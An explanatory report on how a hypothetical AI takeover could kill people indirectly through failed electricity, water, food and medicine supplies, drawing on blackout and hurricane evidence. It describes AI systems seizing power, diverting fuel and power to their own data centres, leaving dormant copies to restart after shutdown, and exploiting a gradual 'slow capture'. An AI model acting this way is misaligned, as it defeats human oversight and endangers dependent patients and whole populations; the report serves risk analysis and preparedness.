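# Indirect deaths from infrastructure and supply-chain collapse during an AI takeover

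## What counts as an indirect death in an AI takeover

An indirect death results from the loss of a service or supply rather than from an act aimed at killing. If AI systems seized control of the world against human wishes, very many people could die this way even if killing was not one of the systems' goals.

Losing a city's power and water can harm a person with kidney failure even if nobody attacks the person or the clinic. A haemodialysis machine cleans the person's blood in place of the kidneys, usually three times a week, using a stream of treated fluid. One four-hour session takes 7 to 16 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 300 to 800 litres of water, including what the purification equipment rejects, according to the review *Allo-Hemodialysis*. Without power and water, the sessions end, and waste and fluid build up in the body.

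*Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal* (So and Li, 2024) covers 186 patients of an Australian kidney service who stopped haemodialysis and died. The median time from last session to death was six days; 37% were alive after a week and 13% after two. These patients had a median age of 76, and many stopped because they were already dying of another illness, so a fitter person might live longer. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* cites a study of 259,343 patients with a similar median, in which those who stopped dialysis lived a median of seven days and only 4.4% of them lived more than thirty.

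### Takeover, and four ways to die in one

"Takeover" describes who holds power. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a working definition with two conditions. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions, with no other group of humans controlling them, and they must seize effectively all power without getting it through deals with humans that they largely honour. This excludes a general who uses obedient AI to capture a country. The speaker in a FAR.AI talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses the word as shorthand for "total human disempowerment", which, like Redwood's definition, doesn't require anyone to die.

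People could die in an AI takeover from four causes. AIs might kill people deliberately, to gain or keep power or because they want people dead. Bystanders might die in fighting between AIs and human resisters, or between rival AIs. Services might fail, cutting off electricity, water, food and medicine. Later, industrial expansion (the rapid growth of factories, power plants and computing that AIs run for themselves) might make Earth uninhabitable. Redwood Research mentions boiled oceans and a biosphere dismantled for energy and material.

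This report covers deaths caused by failed services. Redwood Research lists three causes of death in a takeover: killing that helps the takeover succeed or last, industrial expansion, and an active wish to kill. It has no separate category for deaths from failed services, but one is useful because the remedy is different. Someone whose insulin has run out needs a delivery, while someone on a planet that industrial expansion has made too hot to live on needs a shelter or another planet.

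That difference also settles most of the borderline cases. If AIs divert a power station to their own factories and a hospital loses electricity, the patients who die are victims of a service failure, even though the motive was expansion, because the world outside is still habitable and electricity would have saved them. Cutting off a city's water in order to kill its inhabitants is deliberate killing, but cutting its power to disable an army, with no thought for the hospitals on the same grid, is a service failure. Human wars already produce this last kind of case. Farzanegan and Majdzadeh (2026), writing about Iran, Cuba and Gaza, describe governments using the electricity supply as a weapon of coercion. They write that when the power fails, dialysis stops, oxygen is interrupted, and insulin and vaccines are at risk within hours.

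Public health officials draw a similar distinction after storms. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues, 2018) classed a death as direct if the forces of the hurricane caused it, and as indirect if it came from unsafe conditions after the loss of usual services, personal loss or disruption of daily life. Of 129 deaths in three US states, 11 were direct and 115 indirect. The paper's indirect category is wider than the one used here because it includes people who fell off roofs while preparing for the storm. But 47 of the 129 deaths involved a power outage, including 14 among elderly residents of one assisted-living facility that went several days without electricity in hot weather.

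### Excess deaths

Deaths like these are hard to count individually. If a dialysis patient died because the grid failed, the death certificate would probably give kidney failure as the cause and might not mention the power outage. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the first official toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study for the Puerto Rican government that put the toll at 2,975.

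The larger number is an estimate of excess deaths, which are the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred in the same place and period without the disaster. This measure suits deaths from failed services because it doesn't require anyone to decide why a particular person died. Epidemiologists used it during the COVID-19 pandemic for much the same reason. According to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, death certificates are open to coding errors, and the death of someone with both COVID-19 and heart disease could reasonably be attributed to either.

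The weak point in estimating excess deaths is the number of deaths expected without the disaster, which no one can observe. Cowan and colleagues compared the months after Hurricane Maria with the same months a year earlier and found 1,650 more deaths, slightly more than half the government study's figure. Migration probably explains part of the gap. Many people had left the island, so fewer people would have died there even in an ordinary winter. The previous year's total is therefore too high a baseline, which makes the estimate of excess deaths too low.

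*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) provides a more careful baseline. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained statistical models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, accounting for temperature, season, public holidays and COVID-19. They used the best model to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted over the day of the blackout and the following two days (95% credible interval 28 to 300). Portugal had no clear excess.

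Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fell to 72, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died only days earlier than they otherwise would have, or that the extra days may have added noise that hid a brief rise in deaths. The first possibility matters when interpreting the toll of any short disaster, because an excess death can mean the loss of decades of life or only days.

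Excess mortality counts deaths from all causes, so in a takeover it would also fail to separate indirect deaths from direct ones. *Excess mortality in COVID-19-negative people with non-communicable disorders* makes this point about the pandemic, when all-cause totals combined deaths from undetected infections with deaths from a lack of ordinary care. If AIs killed some people while others died because the water was off, the total would include both groups. Isolating the deaths caused by failed services would require comparing the total with that of a takeover in which services kept running, which could only be estimated with a model.

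### How one failure becomes several

Modern services fail together because they depend on each other. Power stations need fuel, and grid operators need communications. Refineries and filling-station pumps need electricity, and tankers need passable roads. Phone masts run on mains power, then on batteries, then on diesel that has to be delivered. Card payments and the systems shops use to reorder stock need both power and a data link. Waterworks need electricity for their pumps and a regular supply of treatment chemicals. Getting food from farms to customers depends on nearly all of these services. So does health care, which also needs its staff to get to work. The New York Times' *Cuban patients are dying because of US blockade, doctors say* describes doctors and nurses walking miles to a children's hospital in Havana during a fuel shortage.

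Governments plan for cascading infrastructure failures. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, and warns of a rapid "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. During the brief Iberian blackout, trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet access failed across the peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025).

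Puerto Rico shows the cascade running for months, and how it reaches a pharmacy. Andrade, Cordova and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, interviewed 40 mayors, emergency workers, clergy and others in ten poorer municipalities. Put in order, with a few details from other studies, their accounts run like this:

1. The hurricane wrecked the grid. Seven of the ten communities went more than six months without electricity.
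2. Hospitals, clinics, pharmacies and water pumps switched to diesel generators, where they had them.
3. Within a couple of weeks diesel ran short in all ten communities. Ambulances, supply trucks and generators were now competing for the same fuel, and blocked roads held up deliveries by anything from a week to a month.
4. With the phones dead, patients and emergency crews could not find out which facilities were open.
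5. Pharmacies closed. Five days after landfall only about 29% of those reporting to a monitoring service were open, as Lavery, Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Notes from the Field*, note.
6. Medicines ran out and trucks could not replace them. Insulin grew warm in dead refrigerators and people threw it away.

Respondents in six of the communities said that neighbours had died for lack of medicines. These accounts are second-hand, and the storm damaged roads and roofs as well as power lines, so the deaths can't be attributed to electrical failure alone. Medicine shortages of this kind are fairly common, however. Lavery and colleagues cite a survey after Hurricane Ivan in 2004 in which 53% of pharmacies in the affected part of Alabama had depleted their supplies.

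Patients can be unable to get medicine even when pharmacies have it in stock. Two weeks before Hurricane Maria, Hurricane Irma forced dialysis patients to leave the US Virgin Islands for San Juan, many with little or no medicine. Pharmacies there had trouble confirming the patients' public insurance because the system that held the records was damaged and offline, according to *Observations from the emergency management of dialysis patients*.

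### Survival window and restoration time

A failure kills people when the restoration time is longer than their survival window. The survival window is how long a person lives after deliveries stop, which is the time local stocks last plus the time the person can live without the supply. The restoration time is how long the service takes to reach that person again.

If a dialysis clinic has enough diesel and water for three days, and a patient would live six days after a final session on day three, power must return within nine days to save the patient. Day eight would be soon enough if the clinic could restart treatment at once, but day ten would be too late.

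Windows vary from person to person, so under this rule the share of a population who die is the share whose window is shorter than the restoration time. Among So and Li's haemodialysis patients, resuming treatment a week after the last session would have been too late for 63%, and resuming after two weeks would have been too late for 87%. Partial supply can lengthen the window. For example, one Puerto Rican dialysis centre took in patients from towns whose centres had closed and gave everyone shorter sessions.

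To prevent deaths, essential services have to reach the people who depend on them, which can happen before the grid is repaired. After its 2025 blackout, Spain was meeting about 99% of electricity demand by seven the next morning. In Puerto Rico, restoring power after Hurricane Maria took more than 200 days, and many communities were without it for far longer than most dialysis patients could live without treatment. Yet *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* (Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found no rise in mortality among the island's dialysis patients, using a national registry that covered 11,652 people from 2012 to 2020, including those who left. Patients still got treatment because some centres brought in generators and water filters from the US mainland, and some patients were treated elsewhere. The share who had a session off the island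 in the following quarter rose from 7.1% to about 13%.

Other evidence suggests that deaths did rise. Cowan and colleagues found that the risk of death from end-stage kidney disease was 17% higher than the year before, and one mayor told Andrade and colleagues of more than 100 dialysis deaths linked to the storm. The registry is better evidence about dialysis patients as a group because it followed them wherever they went and compared them with a trend of almost six years. It could still miss a cluster of deaths in a few cut-off mountain towns, where some of the worst accounts come from.

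Sudan's dialysis patients had no such rescue. The head of the state kidney institute said in Sudan Tribune's *Sudan dialysis deaths hit 50% in first year of war* (2025) that 3,800 of roughly 8,000 patients died in the first year of the civil war as sessions and drugs became unavailable. Not all of those are excess deaths, but losing nearly half the patients in a year is far above the normal rate in Puerto Rico, where about 8% of dialysis patients died in any six-month period before the hurricane.

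For a takeover, the rule leaves open how many people would die if services failed and stayed down, and whether an AI that wanted humanity to survive, for whatever reason, would restore supplies in time to prevent those deaths. Evidence on the first question comes from blackouts, disasters, clinical records and models of infrastructure loss. Answers to the second rest mostly on published arguments about what AIs might want, and Redwood Research calls the topic of its own notes "very speculative".

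No one has observed an AI takeover, and past disasters probably understate the harm from a worldwide collapse because the people affected could get help from places that still worked. Patients in Puerto Rico, for example, could fly to Florida. In a worldwide collapse, no such place would exist, so any rescue would have to come from the AIs unless people could rebuild supply locally.

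## How a takeover could stop essential services without intent to kill

A takeover could interrupt electricity, water, food and medicine in four ways, none of which requires an intent to kill civilians. AI systems that help run those services could stop doing so or start running them for another purpose. Cyberattacks or fighting could damage the equipment. Governments could switch off networks or power to try to stop the AI. Workers could stay at home while payments and fuel deliveries stalled. Several of these would probably happen at once.

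### AI systems stop doing the work, or do it for another purpose

When an AI system stops, a service that relies on it for decisions can fail while its machinery still works. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to forecast sales, place orders, book trucks and pay suppliers. If the AI stops, the warehouses are still full and the trucks still run, but no orders reach the warehouses. Nobody loads the trucks, and the shelves empty once the shops' own stock is gone. On a power grid, operators who lose their forecast of the next day's demand may start too few power stations. They then have to draw on reserves or, if those run short, cut off some customers.

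An AI that ran the same systems for its own purposes could do similar harm while everything appeared to work. Drivers would still get instructions, but the diesel would go to a building site for a new data centre instead of a hospital's generator. Staff might take a while to notice. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why.

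The number of people harmed by either failure would depend on how much of the work AI does. On electricity grids in 2025 and 2026, it mostly advised people. ERCOT, the grid operator that manages 90% of Texas's load, listed only two current uses of machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early warning of equipment faults, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it.

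But AI is moving closer to controlling the power grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing systems with Amazon that could help operators choose where to cut power during a wildfire or keep it flowing in a hurricane. A researcher at the laboratory said the aim was to augment human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

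Some AI already helps the grid respond faster than a person could. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. The researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that the building software more than doubled energy reserves. Losing that software in such a week would shrink the grid's safety margin, which is much less serious than shutting the grid down.

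RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that performance declined as more operators used AI, because operators without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. The same problem might arise if AI failed in some of a grid's control rooms but kept working in others.

The public does not know how much utilities use AI. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that the state's utilities were certainly using it, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A month earlier, New York's regulator had ordered utilities to report on their AI use twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that a state official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a new category of risk.

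Machines do more of the work themselves outside the electricity sector. Large retailers have let software reorder ordinary stock for years. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston that spring. Many tractors steer themselves by satellite, usually with someone in the cab. These examples are not enough to estimate what share of a country's food would stop moving if AI failed, and most trucks still have drivers.

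Whether staff could go back to working by hand depends on the job and on whether they have kept in practice. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within about six hours, largely by sending crews to operate substations manually. The crews had working switches and knew how to use them. Workers in a warehouse where the only record of what is on each shelf is in the software would find working by hand much harder. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that long dependence on AI could make people lose their survival skills and their control over infrastructure.

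Trained staff, manual controls and a simple way to forecast and order without AI would prevent most of these failures. As long as AI mainly advises grid operators, losing it would probably make electricity more expensive and less reliable but not cut off the supply. But an AI able to seize power would probably emerge when more of the world is automated, and losing it then would do more damage.

### Cyberattack or fighting damages equipment

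Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on control systems, the computers that start pumps, open valves and switch circuits. In a cyberattack, these computers fail first. Operators who can no longer trust their screens may shut equipment down as a precaution, or the equipment may run outside safe limits and break. Staff can often restore software or work around it in hours or days, but replacing large electrical equipment can take many months.

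A precautionary shutdown can cause shortages even when nothing has broken. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. The company stopped the pipeline for five days, drivers rushed to buy fuel, and filling stations across the southeast ran out.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that simulated a much larger attack. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers, responding to a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking control of factories. The exercises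 show how people with relevant experience might respond to such an attack, but not how likely one is.

Participants disagreed about what to do before they knew who was responsible, because the best response to China ruled out the best response to a rogue AI. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched the attack, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that guessed wrong could start a war in which bombs would destroy substations that the cyberattack had only switched off.

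Humans fighting the AI could do the same kind of damage. An air strike on a power station that feeds a data centre would also cut power to the homes and clinics on the same lines.

A government would have to arrange most of the proposed remedies beforehand. The participants wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and they discussed manual backups and physical off-switches for machines that an attacker might control.

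### Humans shut down networks or power to stop the AI

People trying to stop a takeover could damage essential services as much as the AI does. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could in principle take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools for fighting the rogue AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumes an extreme case in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

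Nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth produce an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt or destroy electronics, communications and power equipment on the ground. Vermeer expects "massive collateral damage", especially to the electricity supply, and doubts that the pulse would reliably hit its target. Buildings weaken it, and large computing centres may be particularly well shielded, while power lines and attached equipment may be easier to disrupt. The public could therefore lose its electricity while much of the AI's hardware survived. If the AI also had shielded robots or backup copies, people would have cut off the power and communications they needed to keep fighting it. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

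Shutting down the internet would first stop whatever needs a constant connection. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control among the functions at risk. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions failed and for how long. Gruetzemacher thinks disruptions lasting days could cause anything from severe supply shocks to a complete "supply chain catastrophe", and adds that nothing similar has ever happened to modern supply chains.

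Shutting down the internet might not stop the AI. The internet has so many alternative routes that Vermeer considers a complete shutdown very unlikely, and a capable AI might find connections that ordinary users could not. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without using the internet to coordinate.

AI tools would do less damage to infrastructure. One proposed type would find and delete the rogue AI, and another would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Vermeer considers both speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. The second type might also slow computers in hospitals and waterworks. Vermeer thinks none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so the priority should be to prevent such a crisis and to plan for one with other countries in advance.

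Gruetzemacher considers a still more drastic step, the emergency shutdown of power and production, as the last in a series of responses that starts with isolating single systems and moves on to closing data centres and networks. Switching off power could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humans are about to lose control altogether. Many people could die from the shutdown even if it prevented a takeover, and if it failed, the grid would be down with the AI in charge.

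Such an outage could last longer than the repairs. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must keep the measures in place until they have neutralised the AI, because otherwise it could start again. An AI might leave dormant copies on consumers' devices, set to restart when the news showed that restrictions were easing. Engineers might have a power station ready to run within a day while officials spent weeks trying to establish that no copies remained. For a patient who needs dialysis, those weeks would add to the wait for power just as repairs would.

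Officials might also shut down more than they needed to. In all four exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, participants wanted to disconnect systems at risk, but they did not know which were most vulnerable, how to disconnect them, or what the side effects would be. With no better guide, they started from the US government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which includes energy, water, food and health care.

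Disconnecting only the data centres could still disrupt power to homes and hospitals. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and a large data centre that suddenly stops drawing power leaves too much electricity on the system. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes one such event, in which voltage and frequency rose and operators had to step in. They managed it, but the article warns that a larger drop or a badly coordinated reconnection could be harder to handle. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* also warns that sudden drops can limit operators' ability to respond in real time.

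The industry takes these warnings about ordinary operation seriously. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), that sets out essential actions on computational loads such as data centres. A government that cut off every data centre in a region at once could cause the blackout it was trying to avoid. Grid operators could reduce that risk by rehearsing a staged disconnection. Stocks and backup supplies would limit the harm from a wider shutdown.

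### Workers stay home, and payments and fuel stall

Essential services can also fail even when all their equipment works. If people believe that machines have seized power, some workers will stay home out of fear, or to look after children whose schools have closed. Power stations, waterworks and hospitals can run for a while with fewer staff, but the remaining staff tire and maintenance slips. Trucking is harder to sustain with fewer staff, because each truck needs a driver.

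Payments could fail at about the same time, either because networks are down or because banks close while they work out who is in charge. A fuel distributor that doesn't expect payment has little reason to send a tanker. Without fuel, workers who are willing to come in can't get there, so the shortage spreads to services that still had enough staff. Diesel ran short in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria even though the currency and the government were still intact.

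Britain had a mild version of this in September 2000, when farmers and truck drivers blockaded refineries and fuel depots to protest against fuel tax. The country had plenty of fuel, but tankers stopped leaving, motorists queued to fill up, and within about a week most filling stations had run out. Some hospitals cancelled operations. Deliveries resumed once the protesters went home. In a takeover, there might be no clear point at which people could agree that the danger had passed.

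Smith and colleagues write that two of the groups in RAND's exercises wanted to prevent panic and to understand how people might act against the AI on their own. Governments, or an AI in control, could keep more workers in their jobs by guaranteeing wages and payments to suppliers, reserving fuel for essential staff, and telling people plainly which places were safe. Many people would probably keep working anyway, as the doctors and nurses in Havana did.

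### Why an AI might protect the services it needs

An AI that runs on human-built infrastructure has a reason to keep that infrastructure working. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes this case in a blog post responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people operate, using parts that other people make. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key firms at each step and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would therefore probably doom itself. The post is about deliberate killing, but the AI would also lose the workers it depends on if they starved after essential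 services stopped.

AI Impacts considers several objections. The AI could learn to do the work itself, but it would risk its future unless it tested those skills first, and people would more easily notice an AI making chips or running its own grid than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled workers to help, but a great many people across the world would have to cooperate. If the AI didn't care whether it survived, the argument would fail, but an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

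A reader gives a better reply in a comment below the post, agreeing that an AI would need the Earth to stay fit for humans for at least some time, but arguing that the post overstates the AI's difficulties by ignoring obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI could stockpile processors or run fewer of them. It could then do without chip engineers for years, although it would still need people or robots to keep the grid running every day. An AI that depends on humans would therefore have much more reason to protect grid workers than the rest of the economy. The rogue AI in Vermeer's analysis can survive without human maintainers, so it would not have this reason to protect anyone.

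A gradual seizure of power might need no disruption. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which organisations come to depend on AI over several years while their staff lose skills and oversight weakens. Gruetzemacher classes this as an accidental loss of control, but AIs that sought power could exploit the same dependence. By the time people had lost control, the AIs would already be running deliveries and would gain nothing by interrupting them. If nobody saw an attack, governments would have no reason to shut down the internet, nor workers to stay at home. A fast but nearly bloodless seizure could also leave the equipment intact, though frightened people might still stop work.

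### Where the AI's needs and people's needs diverge

An AI acting out of self-interest would protect only the services, places and people it depended on. People need more from each service than the AI does.

| Service | What an AI could need it for | What people need beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data centres, chip plants and factories | Supply to homes, clinics and water pumps |
| Water | Cooling and chip-making | Safe drinking water in every home |
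| Food | Feeding the workers it relies on | Feeding everyone else |
| Medicines | Keeping those workers fit | Treating children, retired people and the chronically ill |

When electricity supply falls short, grid operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the system running. An AI running the grid could decide to keep data centres on and turn homes off, and it would not need to be hostile to do this. RAND warns that an AI might divert electricity from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. During a cold week, people in those homes could die even though the AI was only trying to run the grid well.

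Data centres with their own power stations would make it easier for an AI to neglect the public grid. In January 2026, New York had 48 large projects, many of them data centres, waiting to connect to the grid, with a combined demand of more than 11 gigawatts. The state wants data centres to pay more for their connections or supply their own energy, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Advancing the Energize NY Development Initiative*. This would protect households from higher bills, but data centres that supplied their own energy could keep some AI systems running while the public grid was down. These data centres would still need fuel, spare parts and maintenance crews. An AI that relied on them would therefore have a reason to protect a gas pipeline and its workers, but much less reason to protect the power lines that supply a city.

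An AI would still have to support more people than worked for it. Power-station crews have families, and they may not turn up if their children are hungry or the local hospital has closed. Farmers, shopkeepers and doctors would have to keep working to support these households. But the AI might have no such reason to support a region without mines, factories or data centres that it used, and most of the world's people could live in such regions.

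An AI can also wait out a longer blackout than a person can. It can restart from stored copies when power returns, so it could accept a two-week blackout to win a fight, or repair the grid in whatever order suited its factories. Few people who depend on dialysis would survive two weeks without it.

The AI would no longer depend on human workers once robots could run the grid, mine materials and make chips. After that, it would keep people supplied only if it had some other reason to.

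## Loss of electricity and water

How long people would be without power depends mostly on whether a takeover switched the grid off or destroyed its large equipment. Engineers can restart an intact grid in hours or days. If large transformers are destroyed, parts of the grid could stay without power for a year or more. Piped water usually fails some hours or days after the electricity, because waterworks need electricity to run their pumps but most have some backup power.

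### How a grid fails

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Operators monitor this balance by measuring the frequency of the current, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

European rules require some power stations to start correcting a fall in grid frequency within two seconds and to respond fully within thirty (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*). If that isn't enough, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers, a step called load shedding. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage, and the whole grid can go down in seconds.

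The Texas power grid came close to collapse in February 2021. Gas wells, pipelines and power stations froze just as people turned up their heating. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and many power stations would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by about 20 gigawatts. That saved the grid, but more than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days.

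Load shedding did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 because the fault was that the voltage was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence. At 12:32:57, wind and solar plants near Granada that were supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. While connected, they had also helped hold the voltage down, so it rose, and other plants disconnected to protect their equipment. The grid lost 727 megawatts around Badajoz 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

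The automatic switches did cut customers off, but load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation. It also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Spain had equipment that lowers voltage, but staff switched it by hand. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Manual control helped Ukrainian crews restore power in 2015, but it is too slow to stop a collapse that takes 24 seconds.

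### Restarting without outside power

A power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and control systems before it can start generating, and this normally comes from the grid. After a total blackout, some stations have to start from their own batteries or generators, which engineers call a black start. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because they need only enough power to open the gates that let water into the turbines.

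The first station powers a nearby one, and together they supply a small "island" of the grid. Operators add customers a block at a time, since too much demand at once would stop the generators again. Operators can join two islands once they are synchronized.

Spain had eight of these islands running three hours after its blackout, although some first attempts had failed, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Its gas plants raised their output from about 5 gigawatts before the blackout to about 12 during the recovery, according to Linnert and colleagues. The nuclear reactors that had been running could not help, as they had shut down safely and were relying on emergency generators for cooling. Portugal restarted its northern grid from a gas plant that it keeps only as a reserve. By four the next morning, every substation on Spain's transmission grid had power again, according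 to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

Spain also had help from its neighbours. France re-energised a line into Catalonia within an hour and later supplied up to 2 gigawatts, and Morocco sent 900 megawatts. If every country's grid were down, each would have to rely on its own black-start stations.

A grid is harder to restart after weeks without power than after a few hours. The switches in substations run on batteries, which may be flat within a day or so. Crews would then have to take generators to each site, with little fuel and no phones. A government would face this problem, even if nobody had damaged anything, if it cut the power to stop an AI and kept it off while officials searched for hidden copies. So would an AI that neglected the public grid during a fight and later decided to repair it.

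### Replacing large transformers

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity to send it along power lines and lower it again for customers. A grid can't deliver much power without them, however many power stations survive. Losing a large share of them would black out a country, but utilities could cope with losing a few by sending power around them where possible or rationing what the remaining ones can carry.

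Large transformers are hard to replace because they are nearly one-offs. Manufacturers make about 1.3 units of each design on average, and the biggest weigh around 400 tons, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). A spare built for one substation may therefore not fit another, and moving it can require special railway wagons or road vehicles. Pereira also notes that the United States has few manufacturers and that many large transformers stand in isolated, unprotected places.

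Customers now wait more than two years for a new transformer. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by advisers to the US president, cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that the average wait rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. One US factory told the advisers it had a five-year wait. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine. Power Peak Digest gives waits of two to three years for Europe and North America, and three to six years in some cases.

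Forecasts differ on whether the wait will shorten. Power Peak Digest reports that delivery times have largely stopped growing and that factory expansions planned for 2026 to 2028 could reduce them. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect US supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. Both forecasts cover ordinary demand, not the demand that would follow if a war or an electromagnetic pulse destroyed hundreds of transformers at once.

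Part of the wait for a new transformer is spent behind other customers' orders, and a government or an AI in control could order a factory to serve a city's substation first. But production alone takes 12 to 24 months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). An AI with many robots might shorten that. Transformer factories also need electricity, special steel and copper, so a worldwide power failure would stop them, and someone would have to restore their power before they could make replacements.

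### What stops working, and when

Heating and cooling stop at once. Most gas boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls, so a house with a full gas supply still goes cold over several hours. In hot weather, top-floor flats and care homes can become dangerous within a day without fans or air conditioning. People who turn to generators, barbecues and cooking stoves risk poisoning from carbon monoxide, a gas with no smell that can kill a family in a closed room. Konstantinoudis and Riou note that carbon monoxide and fires accounted for four of the eight deaths that officials reported in the Iberian blackout.

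During a power outage, medical equipment at home works only until its battery runs out. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electrical medical equipment, rising to nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Lifts stop when the power fails, and people who can't manage stairs are stuck in their homes. There were 800 lift rescues in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. Tall buildings also lose running water because their pumps stop. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes this happening in New York buildings of more than six floors in 2003.

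Phones usually last a little longer. Mobile masts often have two to eight hours of battery power, and some have generators. Once the masts fail, people can't call an ambulance or find out where to get water. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that households went an average of 41 days without mobile coverage between the hurricane and the end of 2017. In the most remote areas, 8.8% said they had been unable to reach the emergency services by phone.

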